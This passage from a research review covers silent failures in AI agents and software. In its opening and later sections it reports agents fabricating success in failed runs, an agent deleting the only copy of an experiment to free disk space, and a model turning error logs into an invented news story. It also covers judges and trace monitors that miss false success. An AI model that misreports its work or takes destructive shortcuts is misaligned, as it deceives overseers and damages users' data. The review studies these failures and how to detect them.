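Some agents went further and invented evidence. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of their failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover, so the reports became less reliable just when a supervisor most needed accurate ones. In 25 runs from a dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

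A truthful report of success can still omit damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its checks, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. Code that passes its tests can also contain security faults, and *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms 170 such silent failures in 1,030 runs.

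Agents report more accurately if they have to measure the result before claiming it is finished. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents worked on computer-aided design tasks. When they answered in a single attempt, they claimed to be done in 153 of 156 cases, and 22 attempts were silent failures. When they measured the design first, silent failures fell to 5 of 156. A program can measure a design's dimensions, but not every office task produces something a program can measure.

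### Twenty-two incidents in one production system

A benchmark grades the final result immediately, but in ordinary use a wrong result may go unread for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal-assistant system that had run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collected information, maintained a knowledge base and sent digests to the user through messaging services. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

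Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. Wu and an AI collaborator reconstructed the whole chain of causes for each incident, then sorted the incidents by the mechanism that hid the error.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the computer or operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at invalid characters and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
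| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A digest failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which omitted the real cause, an exhausted quota |
| Chained fabrication | 4 | A language model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Omitted operating steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

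Wu puts the silent periods at 13 hours to 60 days, although the incidents also include a nine-hour outage. The longest silent periods occurred at untested connections between simple parts, such as a program and the operating system's permissions, and had little to do with complicated code.

In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking access to the backup disk and the tools the operators used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the operators' diagnostic program recorded as normal. Wu and the AI collaborator rejected six explanations before they found the real one in the operating system's log.

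The 13-hour case began when an agent finished a task and saved a note about it in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent treated the file as a scratchpad, but the system reserved that name for special instructions. If the file contained any text, the system instructed the model to answer with a short code unless something needed attention, and another component removed the code from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed.

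Only some of the 22 incidents started with a mistake by a language model. Many were ordinary software and configuration faults that would have been just as hard to see in a system without a language model. The study is therefore better evidence of how long errors last in the systems around an agent than of how often agents make them.

### How logged errors became a "platform crisis"

The fabrication incidents are the ones that Wu considers specific to systems built on language models. In the best-documented case, a nightly job summarised about 290 notes and then looked for themes across the summaries. The error went through six steps:

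1. A note contained a malformed character that had come from scraped text.
2. The program crashed while writing its request to the language model, so the request was incomplete.
3. The component that passes requests to the model rejected it with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed this error to the channel that the job used for its results, and the job stored the error messages as if they were summaries.
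5. The model received the stored text with an instruction to find common themes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The model had invented the crisis in the digest by building a plausible story around a collection of error messages, much as its instructions asked it to do with any other text. If the job had stopped, the user might have wondered why no digest had arrived. Instead, a well-written digest arrived on schedule, which suggested that the system was working.

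Wu distinguishes three kinds of cause in this and most other incidents. Here, the malformed character triggered the problem, the logging function amplified it by mixing errors with results, and the lack of any check on the stored text concealed it. Repairing the character would have prevented only this case, because other malformed text would arrive sooner or later. The most important repair added three symbols, `>&2`, which send diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

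Software can fabricate output without a language model. In another incident, the model call in a weekly review failed, and a simple backup script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had worked. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Who noticed, and what the audit prevented

People found roughly 70% of the incidents by looking at what the system had sent them. They noticed that a digest seemed shallow, or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, and these sessions kept finding more than the automatic checks did. A supervisor who waited for an alert, as the user of a level 3 driving system does, would have received no usable one in any of the 22 incidents.

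The tests' share of discoveries had to be close to zero because Wu chose only silent incidents, and an error caught by a test would not have become one. The 70% figure is more informative, but it is rough and comes from a system with an unusually attentive operator.

For each of the first 15 incidents, Wu also examined whether the configuration and behaviour checks that existed beforehand could have caught it, and whether those added afterwards would block the same kind of error.

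| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the earlier checks have fully caught the incident? | 0 of 15 |
| Could they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Would the later checks block a recurrence, at least in part? | 13 of 15 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, the error involved something that nobody had thought to check. Wu concludes that such checks are good at stopping known errors from returning and poor at predicting new ones. This is plausible, but the zero has the same selection bias as the tests' share. Any error that the earlier checks stopped would not be on the list, so the checks may still have prevented some errors.

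The figure of 13 out of 15 is a judgement about future protection, which the study was too short to test fully. The study contains evidence that a repair alone may not last. Two days after the operators fixed a missing import in one script, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. When the operators wrote an automatic scan for an error's whole class, that error did not return before the study ended.

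For months, 67 of the checks ran no code and therefore always passed. The operators discovered this when they deliberately introduced a violation and a new check still passed.

These figures all describe one system over eight weeks. Its two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents without an independent coder, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident reports are public, so others can check the work. The figures omit errors that nobody had discovered by the end of the study, so some errors may well have stayed silent for more than 60 days.

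*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) describes an attempt to automate the human reader's checks. The program searched the system's messages for signs of earlier fabrications and passed suspicious ones to a language model. In a test, it caught all six known patterns but none of four new ones. It raised no alarms in 12 days of live use, but its accuracy over that period is unknown because nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. The program itself also failed silently ten times during development.

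By then the collection had grown to 24 incidents, and 16 of them had left no message whose content could reveal the error. People had still found about 15 of the original 22. At least seven of those discoveries must therefore have relied on something other than a message's content, such as the absence of an expected message, which a program that reads only delivered messages cannot detect.

### Which controls could reach the error

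For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged which controls could have detected the error and acted on the affected part of the system. More than one control could qualify for the same run.

| Control | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 70 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the actual state of files or data | 41 |
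| A rule that stops runs without progress | 38 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |
| Human review | 31 |
| Tests | 20 |

Requiring a source for every stored fact was the most direct control in 20 runs, more runs than for any other control, because it would have exposed many fabrications. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, if something else had detected the error. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

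These are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. A language model made them, and Wang and colleagues have no human labels to compare with the model's. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in closed test environments, and no run in the sample damaged an outside system. The figures may be quite different for an agent that changes a company's live records.

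The top row calls for caution because tests of actual judges suggest that they may overlook evidence available to them, as the agents did. Advani asked five language models whether conversations had ended in false success and measured how well they separated these cases from real successes using AUROC. This is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge reached 0.64, even though some versions of the test included the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the work was complete. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the best of six judges located the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

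Intervening during the run is even harder. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the beginning of each run and asked whether the agent had passed the point of no recovery. The model identified 18.2% of the runs that had passed this point when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements.

### Detecting silent failures from traces

Other researchers look for failures in traces, which record every call to an agent, tool or language model, with its duration and status. They hope that a failed run has an unusual pattern even if its final answer looks normal. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. The researchers reduced each trace to 16 features, such as the number of steps and the total time, and trained several programs to separate normal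 runs from anomalous ones.

| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 98% | 95% |
| SVDD | Normal runs only | 96% | 90% |
| K-means | Unlabelled runs | 85% | 83% |

These scores are weaker evidence about silent errors than the title suggests. A run counted as anomalous if it contained an explicit error status, called any agent or tool more than once, or left the path that an expert had defined. An error with an explicit status is not silent in the sense used here. A repeated call may be sensible, for instance when an agent needs two internet searches. Repeated calls also increase the number of steps, which was among the features the programs relied on most, so the programs could predict the label partly by counting steps.

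Pathak and colleagues list missing details in the final answer among the silent failures, but their labels did not cover such omissions. The best program missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test. Those runs were mostly short, without repeated calls or errors, and strayed only slightly from the expected path. They resemble the mistakes a supervisor would find hardest to notice. The paper lists 4,275 runs in the stock-market dataset, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725, which fits the reported test results.

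Later work shows how much the score depends on easy cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried to detect failures in simulated customer-service tasks by comparing the internal activity of the agent's model with its activity in successful runs. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. When they left out every run with a tool error, its score fell to 0.624, with an uncertainty range from 0.523, barely above chance, to 0.720. That comparison included only 73 failures and 62 successes. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should review first.

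A simpler detector by Advani, which looked for characteristic words in the conversations, did better on false success, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A reviewer who read the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, and half of the conversations read would be false alarms. Advani contrasts this 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the comparison is uneven. The published figures imply that almost half of the judge's test cases were false successes, so even a perfect ranking would have placed only about a fifth of them in the top 10%. The detector's AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

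### How wrong records accumulate

Suppose an agent processes 400 records a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. That is two wrong records a day. If nobody notices for 21 days, the number is

*400 × 0.005 × 21 = 42 wrong records.*

The agent has processed 8,400 records by then, and 99.5% of them are correct, so someone who opens a few at random will probably see nothing unusual. About one record would be wrong if the error stayed silent for 13 hours, the shortest time in Wu's range, and 120 would be wrong if it stayed silent for 60 days, the longest.

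The 42 records are only the direct errors. Other programs may have used them to create invoices, send letters or calculate monthly totals. Those programs have had three weeks to use a record from the first day, and correcting it does not recall a letter already sent. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the agent consults earlier records when it creates new ones, it may copy its own mistakes, and the number of errors will grow faster.

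The work needed to correct the errors depends on whether they have something in common. If the agent misread one supplier's date format, an employee can search for that supplier's records and correct them together. If the errors have no common feature, someone may have to compare all 8,400 records with their sources to find the 42 that are wrong.

Even an imperfect detector could shorten the delay considerably. If it had the same rates of detection and false alarms on these records as Advani's detector had on the customer-service conversations, it would flag about 23 records a day, one or two of which would contain errors. A clerk who checked all 23 carefully would usually find an error on the first day. But more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, because errors are much rarer here than in Advani's data. The clerk would have to keep checking just as carefully after weeks in which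 almost every flagged record was correct.

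## How long software bugs stay hidden, and what late discovery costs

The longest failure in Wu's assistant lasted 60 days, which is short by the standards of large software projects. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, half of the bugs with a documented origin survived for more than eight months, and a few for about 20 years. Researchers can measure these delays because version-control programs, unlike databases that overwrite old values, keep every change to the code with its date.

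### Dating a bug from its fix

Programmers save their changes to a shared project in commits, each of which records the author, the date and the edited lines. Researchers date a bug by tracing back from the commit that fixed it to the commit that introduced it. The time between the two is the bug's lifetime, which includes both the time before anyone detected the bug and the time developers then took to write the fix.

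When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they often name the commit that caused it in a line beginning with `Fixes:` in the new commit's message. For other projects, researchers often look for the cause with SZZ, an algorithm that looks up which commits had last touched the lines a fix changed.

A bug can look younger than it is if its age is measured from the last commit to change the faulty line, because that commit may only have renamed a variable. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects earlier measurements of such errors. Tracing whole lines identified the right commit in 75% to 91% of cases. SZZ, which traces bugs to the commits that introduced them, gave different output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes when it used a different algorithm to compare file versions.

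Missing checks are especially hard to trace, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no faulty line to look up. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which covers 3,663 security flaws, developers mostly removed the flaws by adding code that checks inputs. Each flaw came from at least four commits on average, so it often had no single date of origin.

Estimates of a bug's lifetime can vary considerably with the method used. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) gives minimum and maximum lifetimes for 549 vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone software. The minimum estimates average 883 days, and the maximum estimates average 1,350.

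In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measure a vulnerability's lifetime from the first commit that contributed to it to the last commit that fixed it. In one Linux case, a developer introduced a flaw in 2015, and a clean-up removed it about a year later. A new feature brought it back six months after that, and developers fixed it within another month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period of about a year and a half because nobody had labelled the clean-up as a security fix, so people who install only critical patches probably kept the flaw throughout.

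Researchers can date only bugs that have been found. A bug introduced last year also cannot yet have a lifetime of five years, a limitation that statisticians call right-censoring. Recent bugs therefore seem short-lived, because the long-lived ones among them have not been found yet.

### Lifetimes in large projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated lifetimes for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average lifetime was about four years, ranging from about two in the web browser Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. They checked their method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. The method estimates the average of a large group well but cannot reliably date a single vulnerability.

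The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. With an average of four years, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after *t* years is

*e^(−t/4).*

That gives 78% still undiscovered after one year, 37% after four and 8% after ten. The median is 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8 years. Under an exponential distribution, a vulnerability that has already lasted four years will last another four on average. These figures apply only to vulnerabilities that somebody eventually finds.

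The kernel data include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 pairs of faulty and fixing commits from the `Fixes:` lines. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. These old bugs raise the mean to three times the median.

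*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meneely and Meyers, 2023) cites a study of security fixes by Li and Paxson (2017). Li and Paxson calculated the median bug lifetime in each project, then took the median of those values. It was 438 days for security flaws and longer for other bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe this as a lower bound.

| Data | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
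| Vulnerabilities in 11 projects (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | about 4 years | about 2.8 years, if exponential |
| Linux kernel bugs fixed since 2005 (Qu) | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Linux kernel bugs fixed in 2025 (Qu) | 2.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Security flaws, lower bound (Li and Paxson) | not given here | 1.2 years |

Some kinds of bug take much longer to find than others. In Qu's data, race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, lasted 5.1 years on average, with a median of 2.6. Errors in which a program follows an empty memory reference often cause a crash, and they lasted a median of 0.7 years.

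One kernel bug lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. A programmer fixing a different bug removed a line that lowered the count. In rare cases the kernel then counted the same use twice, so it never freed the object. The developer who fixed the bug reproduced it by running a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. In ordinary use, the bug slowly leaked memory, and few people would have traced the leak to the missing line.

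Qu also compares bugs by the year they were introduced. Developers fixed 69% of the 2022 bugs within a year, compared with 0% of the 2010 bugs, which Qu interprets as real progress. Detection may well have improved, since kernel developers now have better automatic testing tools, but developers probably fixed some of the 2010 bugs within a year too. The `Fixes:` line was probably not yet in use, so those repairs left no record that Qu could count.

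The records are still incomplete, since only about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix include the line. A reader commented at LWN (2025), a news site for Linux developers, that many kernel teams merge an early fix into the original commit before release. The count therefore misses bugs that these teams catch quickly.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Programmers often hear that a bug costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than at the start of a project. The best-known version of this claim is a curve in Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). The curve is based on data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, and it shows the relative cost of a fix rising steeply from one phase of development to the next. A second, flatter line represents small projects.

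Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the evidence for this belief in their paper *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*. Boehm and Victor Basili had put it first in their 2001 "Top 10 list" of findings about software defects. Almost every citation that Menzies and colleagues followed led back to Boehm's book or related work. The original studies did not publish their individual data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether "cost" means working time or money.

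Laurent Bossavit, who wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering* about such claims, is more critical. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), he argues that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited and that one of them found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

Many articles instead cite the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". A blog post by the software company Synopsys, for example, repeats its figures as research results. In the notes *Rubric*, Bossavit concludes that the institute was an internal training programme and that any project data behind the figures date from 1981 or earlier. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, says that the study does not exist. Yet *The Canonical Rework Studies*, a web page of such figures, still presents the study as internal research with data from about 1981 to 1994.

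Writers also often cite a 2002 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its headline estimate is that inadequate software testing cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year. That figure doesn't compare the cost of late and early fixes, so it cannot confirm that late fixes cost 100 times as much.

People also introduced errors when they copied the claim. The essay *Diseased disciplines* describes a copied chart that reversed the claim. The original claim was that an early mistake costs more the later it is detected, but the chart showed that mistakes detected after release cost more the earlier they were made. The underlying study had not accurately recorded repair times and used averages from other studies instead. In *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, a textbook author checks the references behind a similar table and finds that one source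 mentions a factor of 10 to 100 only as an anecdote.

Some real projects reported steep increases. Menzies and colleagues cite a study of five NASA projects that closely matches Boehm's curve. They also cite workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM, who gave ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects. Other data show almost no increase. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The size of the increase therefore seems to depend heavily on the project and the kind of defect.

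### A test in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. For each issue, they compared the time it took to resolve with the number of development phases it had lasted through. They set a high threshold for calling an issue "very much" harder to resolve. The effort in a late phase had to exceed the sum for all earlier phases. For example, if a fix takes one hour each in requirements, design and coding, it would have to take more than three hours in testing.

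They found no such effect, and in the great majority of comparisons repair time did not rise significantly. They suggest that modern tools have made late changes easier than they were in the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards. The belief was still strong among the 16 professional programmers they surveyed, whose median agreement with a version of it was 5 on a five-point scale.

All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a development method in which programmers log their work in detail. Two of the researchers worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which promotes the method. The researchers argue that the method mainly records what a team does and could not eliminate a large effect by itself. That may be true, but the sample includes no teams that used other methods, so the study cannot test it. Teams that keep careful logs may also find their most difficult errors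 early, so that the errors found late take less effort to fix because they were simpler to begin with.

The study's measure is narrower than the popular claim. Phases are not the same as calendar time, since a bug can pass through two phases in two weeks or stay in one for a year. The study also measures only the work of resolving an issue, not any money a customer lost in the meantime.

### Repairing the code, the damage and the data

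People who argue about the cost of late discovery often combine three separate things: the effort to repair the code, the damage the error causes before anyone discovers it, and the work of correcting data that the faulty code has already changed.

Suppose an agent edits an invoicing program and the new version leaves a €15 delivery fee off 2% of invoices. The company sends 200 invoices a day, so four a day are wrong. It decides not to collect the missing fees later. A clerk needs 15 minutes to correct each invoice in the accounts, and a programmer needs two hours to repair the code. Each costs €50 an hour.

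| Discovery after | Repair of the code | Lost fees | Repair of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | €100 | €60 | €50 | €210 |
| 21 days | €100 | €1,260 | €1,050 | €2,410 |
| 180 days | €100 | €10,800 | €9,000 | €19,900 |

The total cost after 180 days is about 95 times the total after one day, close to the famous factor of 100, even though the code is no harder to repair. A study of repair effort would correctly report no increase, because the repair takes two hours in every case.

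The costs do not always grow this evenly. If one database command can correct every invoice, repairing the data costs almost the same after six months as after a day. If the company deletes its last correct backup after 30 days, the cost may jump on day 31. The code can also become harder to repair if programmers write other code that depends on the faulty behaviour.

A security flaw can continue to cause damage after developers fix it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) therefore distinguishes between the time a flaw exists in the source code and the time an attacker can exploit it. The exploitable period starts when developers release the faulty version and ends when a user installs the patch. If developers fix a flaw before the release, there is no exploitable period, however long the flaw was in the code.

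### What happens to agent-written code after merging

On the code-hosting site GitHub, programmers and agents usually propose a change as a pull request, which becomes part of the project when someone merges it. Since 2025, researchers have tracked merged agent code to see how often people or agents later have to fix it.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes within 30 days of a merge. They counted a later pull request as a fix if it edited at least one of the same files and a language model judged that it repaired the specific change. A human check of 60 fixes the model had accepted confirmed 54. Such fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with an uncertainty range from 1.10 to 2.39.

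These rates are minimums. The method misses fixes in other files, fixes that took longer than 30 days, and fixes hidden inside larger changes. Half of the fixes it found came within the first week.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Programmers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but by 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. The rate of all corrective changes, which also include security fixes and reverts, was 1.49 times as high for agent code.

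A revert undoes an earlier change completely, so it is a clearer sign of trouble than an edit. Xia and Miller estimate that reverts affected agent lines at 1.42 times the human rate. The uncertainty range runs from 0.57 to 3.54, so agent code could be reverted much more or much less often than human code.

Some of the code counted as human in these comparisons probably came from AI tools, because a programmer can paste in a model's output without leaving a trace. This would make the difference look smaller than it is. Projects also varied widely, and agent code needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review.

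Agents do better on other measurements. In an earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman and Shihab followed agent and human code in 215 projects for at least five months and found that agent lines stayed unchanged for longer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab then repeated the analysis with 88 combinations of methods. The result held up fairly well for agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot. They found no reliable difference between human code and code from Devin, an agent that works more independently.

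A line of code can stay unchanged and still be wrong, as the 19-year kernel bug shows. Researchers therefore try to work out why each change happened, usually from the commit message, which is easy to get wrong. In the earlier study, a program searched messages for the letters "auth" as a sign of security work, but it also matched "Co-authored-by", which agents add to their commits. This made preventive maintenance look more common in agent code (29.7%) than in human code (18.8%). Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also report that Xia and Miller's finding on corrective changes depends on the method used to classify the messages.

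*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for known problems that remain in the code. It examined 302,600 commits by AI coding tools with static analysis, which checks code without running it. Of the 464,900 problems it could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. Most of the problems found concerned style and maintainability, and only 6% were errors that could make the program fail. The study has no human comparison group.

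The share of problems that survived hardly depended on their age, at 21.3% for those less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. One possible reason is that developers fix such problems soon after the merge or not at all, though the older commits also came from different tools and projects. Anyone who ran the same analysis would see these problems, so they are not hidden in the usual sense, but even a detectable error can last for months if nobody looks for it.

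Two of the examples were errors that would stop the program with an error message, but only when somebody ran the affected part. In a software library for Intel's depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin used a variable that did not exist, and the fix came after 42 days. Both repairs were tiny and would have been no harder a year later.

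### What a short follow-up misses

The studies differ widely in how long they follow the code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) compares 1,210 agent changes immediately before and after merging, with no later follow-up. The table also includes work by Popescu and colleagues and by Kraishan, which Rahman, Begoug and Shihab summarise.

| Study | What it counts | Follow-up | Agent code compared with human code |
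|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Any change to added lines | 3 days to 3 weeks | Changed more often |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fixes | 30 days | Fixed more often |
| Kraishan | Later commits to the most-changed file | 90 days | Changed less often or about as often, depending on the agent |
| Rahman, Begoug and Shihab | Any change to added lines | At least 5 months | Changed later for supervised agents; no reliable difference for Devin |
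| Xia and Miller | Corrective changes to lines | Up to 13 months | Corrected more often |

Even a small change in the length of follow-up can affect the result. In Rahman and Shihab's study, lines written by agents and humans changed at almost the same rate during the first 14 days and differed only later, so a two-week study of the same code would have found almost no difference.

A short study would miss a much larger share of latent defects. If vulnerabilities in agent code surfaced at the average pace that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, developers would fix about 2% of them within 30 days, so a 30-day study would miss about 98%. Developers would fix about 12% within 180 days and 22% within a year. Kernel bugs surface faster, but more than four in ten take over a year.

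A short follow-up period can also bias a comparison between agents and humans. Suppose each group introduces 100 defects, and 20 of the agents' defects surface within a month, compared with 30 of the humans'. The agents seem to have made a third fewer mistakes, although they made just as many and theirs were harder to notice. The bias can favor humans instead if maintainers watch agent code more closely and find its defects sooner.

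It is too early to know how long bugs in agent-written code stay hidden. Xia and Miller's data begin in May 2025 because agents contributed relatively little before then. Code merged that month will not be 2.1 years old, the average lifetime of a recorded kernel bug, until mid-2027. It will be 2030 before anyone can count the defects that stayed hidden for five years, and by then the agents that wrote the code will probably be long out of use.

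## Wrong analyses: what spreadsheet and data-analysis research shows

People run most programs many times, so a bug has many chances to cause a visible failure, but they may run an analysis only once. Suppose a company asks an agent why sales fell in one region. The agent combines three files and reports that late deliveries explain 40% of the decline, so the company buys delivery vans. If the true share is 10%, the analysis still runs without an error message. Sales may recover anyway, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the company had spent the money on something else.

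Programmers call a way of telling whether a program's output is correct a "test oracle". For an invoicing program, it can be an invoice that a clerk worked out by hand. People usually ask for an analysis because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the result with. They would reject a share of 140%, but 40% and 10% are equally believable.

A forecast of next month's sales can be checked against the actual figure a month later. Errors in estimates of causes or in historical averages can last much longer, because no later event directly contradicts them. The longest record of such errors comes from research on spreadsheets.

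### Error rates in laboratories and companies

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reviews laboratory experiments in which participants built a spreadsheet from a word problem with a known solution, so the researchers could identify every error. About a thousand people took part, and 51% of their spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

In one task, which its designers meant to be simple, a crew of two takes three eight-hour days to build a wall, so each wall requires 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Someone who forgets the crew size gets 24 hours, which looks just as reasonable. Such omissions were common.

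Researchers also calculate a cell error rate, the percentage of cells that contain an original error. This excludes cells that are wrong only because they use an earlier wrong number. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average rate of 3.9% for 967 people working alone in 14 laboratory studies. Professional programmers do only slightly better, with errors in between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industrial code inspections.

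In field audits, inspectors examine spreadsheets that organisations use. They don't know the correct results, so they can count only the errors they find. The 2016 review reports errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets, most of which commercial auditors had inspected for several days each. It leaves out two older audits from the 2000 review, which together covered 292 spreadsheets and found errors in 21% and 11% of those they inspected. Panko argues that most older audits used methods likely to miss the majority of errors. The larger of the two also counted only errors big enough to require an extra tax payment. Leaving them out is defensible, but it greatly raises the reported share of spreadsheets with errors.

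People underestimate how likely they are to make errors in their spreadsheets. In one experiment that Panko describes, participants estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers later asked who thought they were in the successful 14%, well over half of the class raised their hands.

These participants were students, but experience may not help much. In the wall task, 35% of undergraduates' spreadsheets contained errors, compared with 24% among business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development. Panko reports no significant difference in error rates, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

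### What counts as an error

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker argue that nobody can yet estimate accurately how common spreadsheet errors are or how much they matter, because studies use different definitions, methods and samples. In their earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, errors affected between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition.

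For the new study, 25 volunteers in five organisations each provided a spreadsheet. Two researchers audited each one independently and then discussed every suspicious cell with the person who had built the spreadsheet. Of the 381 issues they raised, 117 turned out to be errors, and the others were poor practice or not a problem. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets contained no confirmed errors.

Correcting the error changed nothing in 47 of the 117 cases. In many of these, a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Such a formula is a latent defect, because it will give a wrong result as soon as the two values differ. Powell and colleagues could measure only its effect on the day of the audit.

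Most of the errors that affected a result changed it by less than 10%, but four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error exceeded $100 million. The errors were concentrated in a few files. Two spreadsheets from one organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while the five from a small consulting firm contained none.

Powell and colleagues probably missed some errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that inspectors in the earlier study averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit cannot show whether the input data are correct or whether the spreadsheet answers the right question.

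| Evidence | Spreadsheets with an error | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments up to 2000 (Panko) | 51% | At least 1–2% |
| Field audits of 1987 and 1992 (Panko) | 21% and 11% | Not reported |
| Intensive inspections, 1995–2001 (Panko) | 94% | 0.4–2.5%, where reported |
| Earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets (Powell and colleagues) | Not given here | 0.8–1.8% of formula cells |
| Audit of 25 spreadsheets (Powell and colleagues) | 64% | Not given |

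The cell error rates in the field are fairly similar, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the errors matter. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) gives a rough expert estimate, based on Panko's separate interviews with two heads of spreadsheet auditing. Both gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called a "show stopper".

### From one cell to the whole spreadsheet

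A low error rate per cell can still make an error somewhere in the spreadsheet very likely. If each of *n* cells is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

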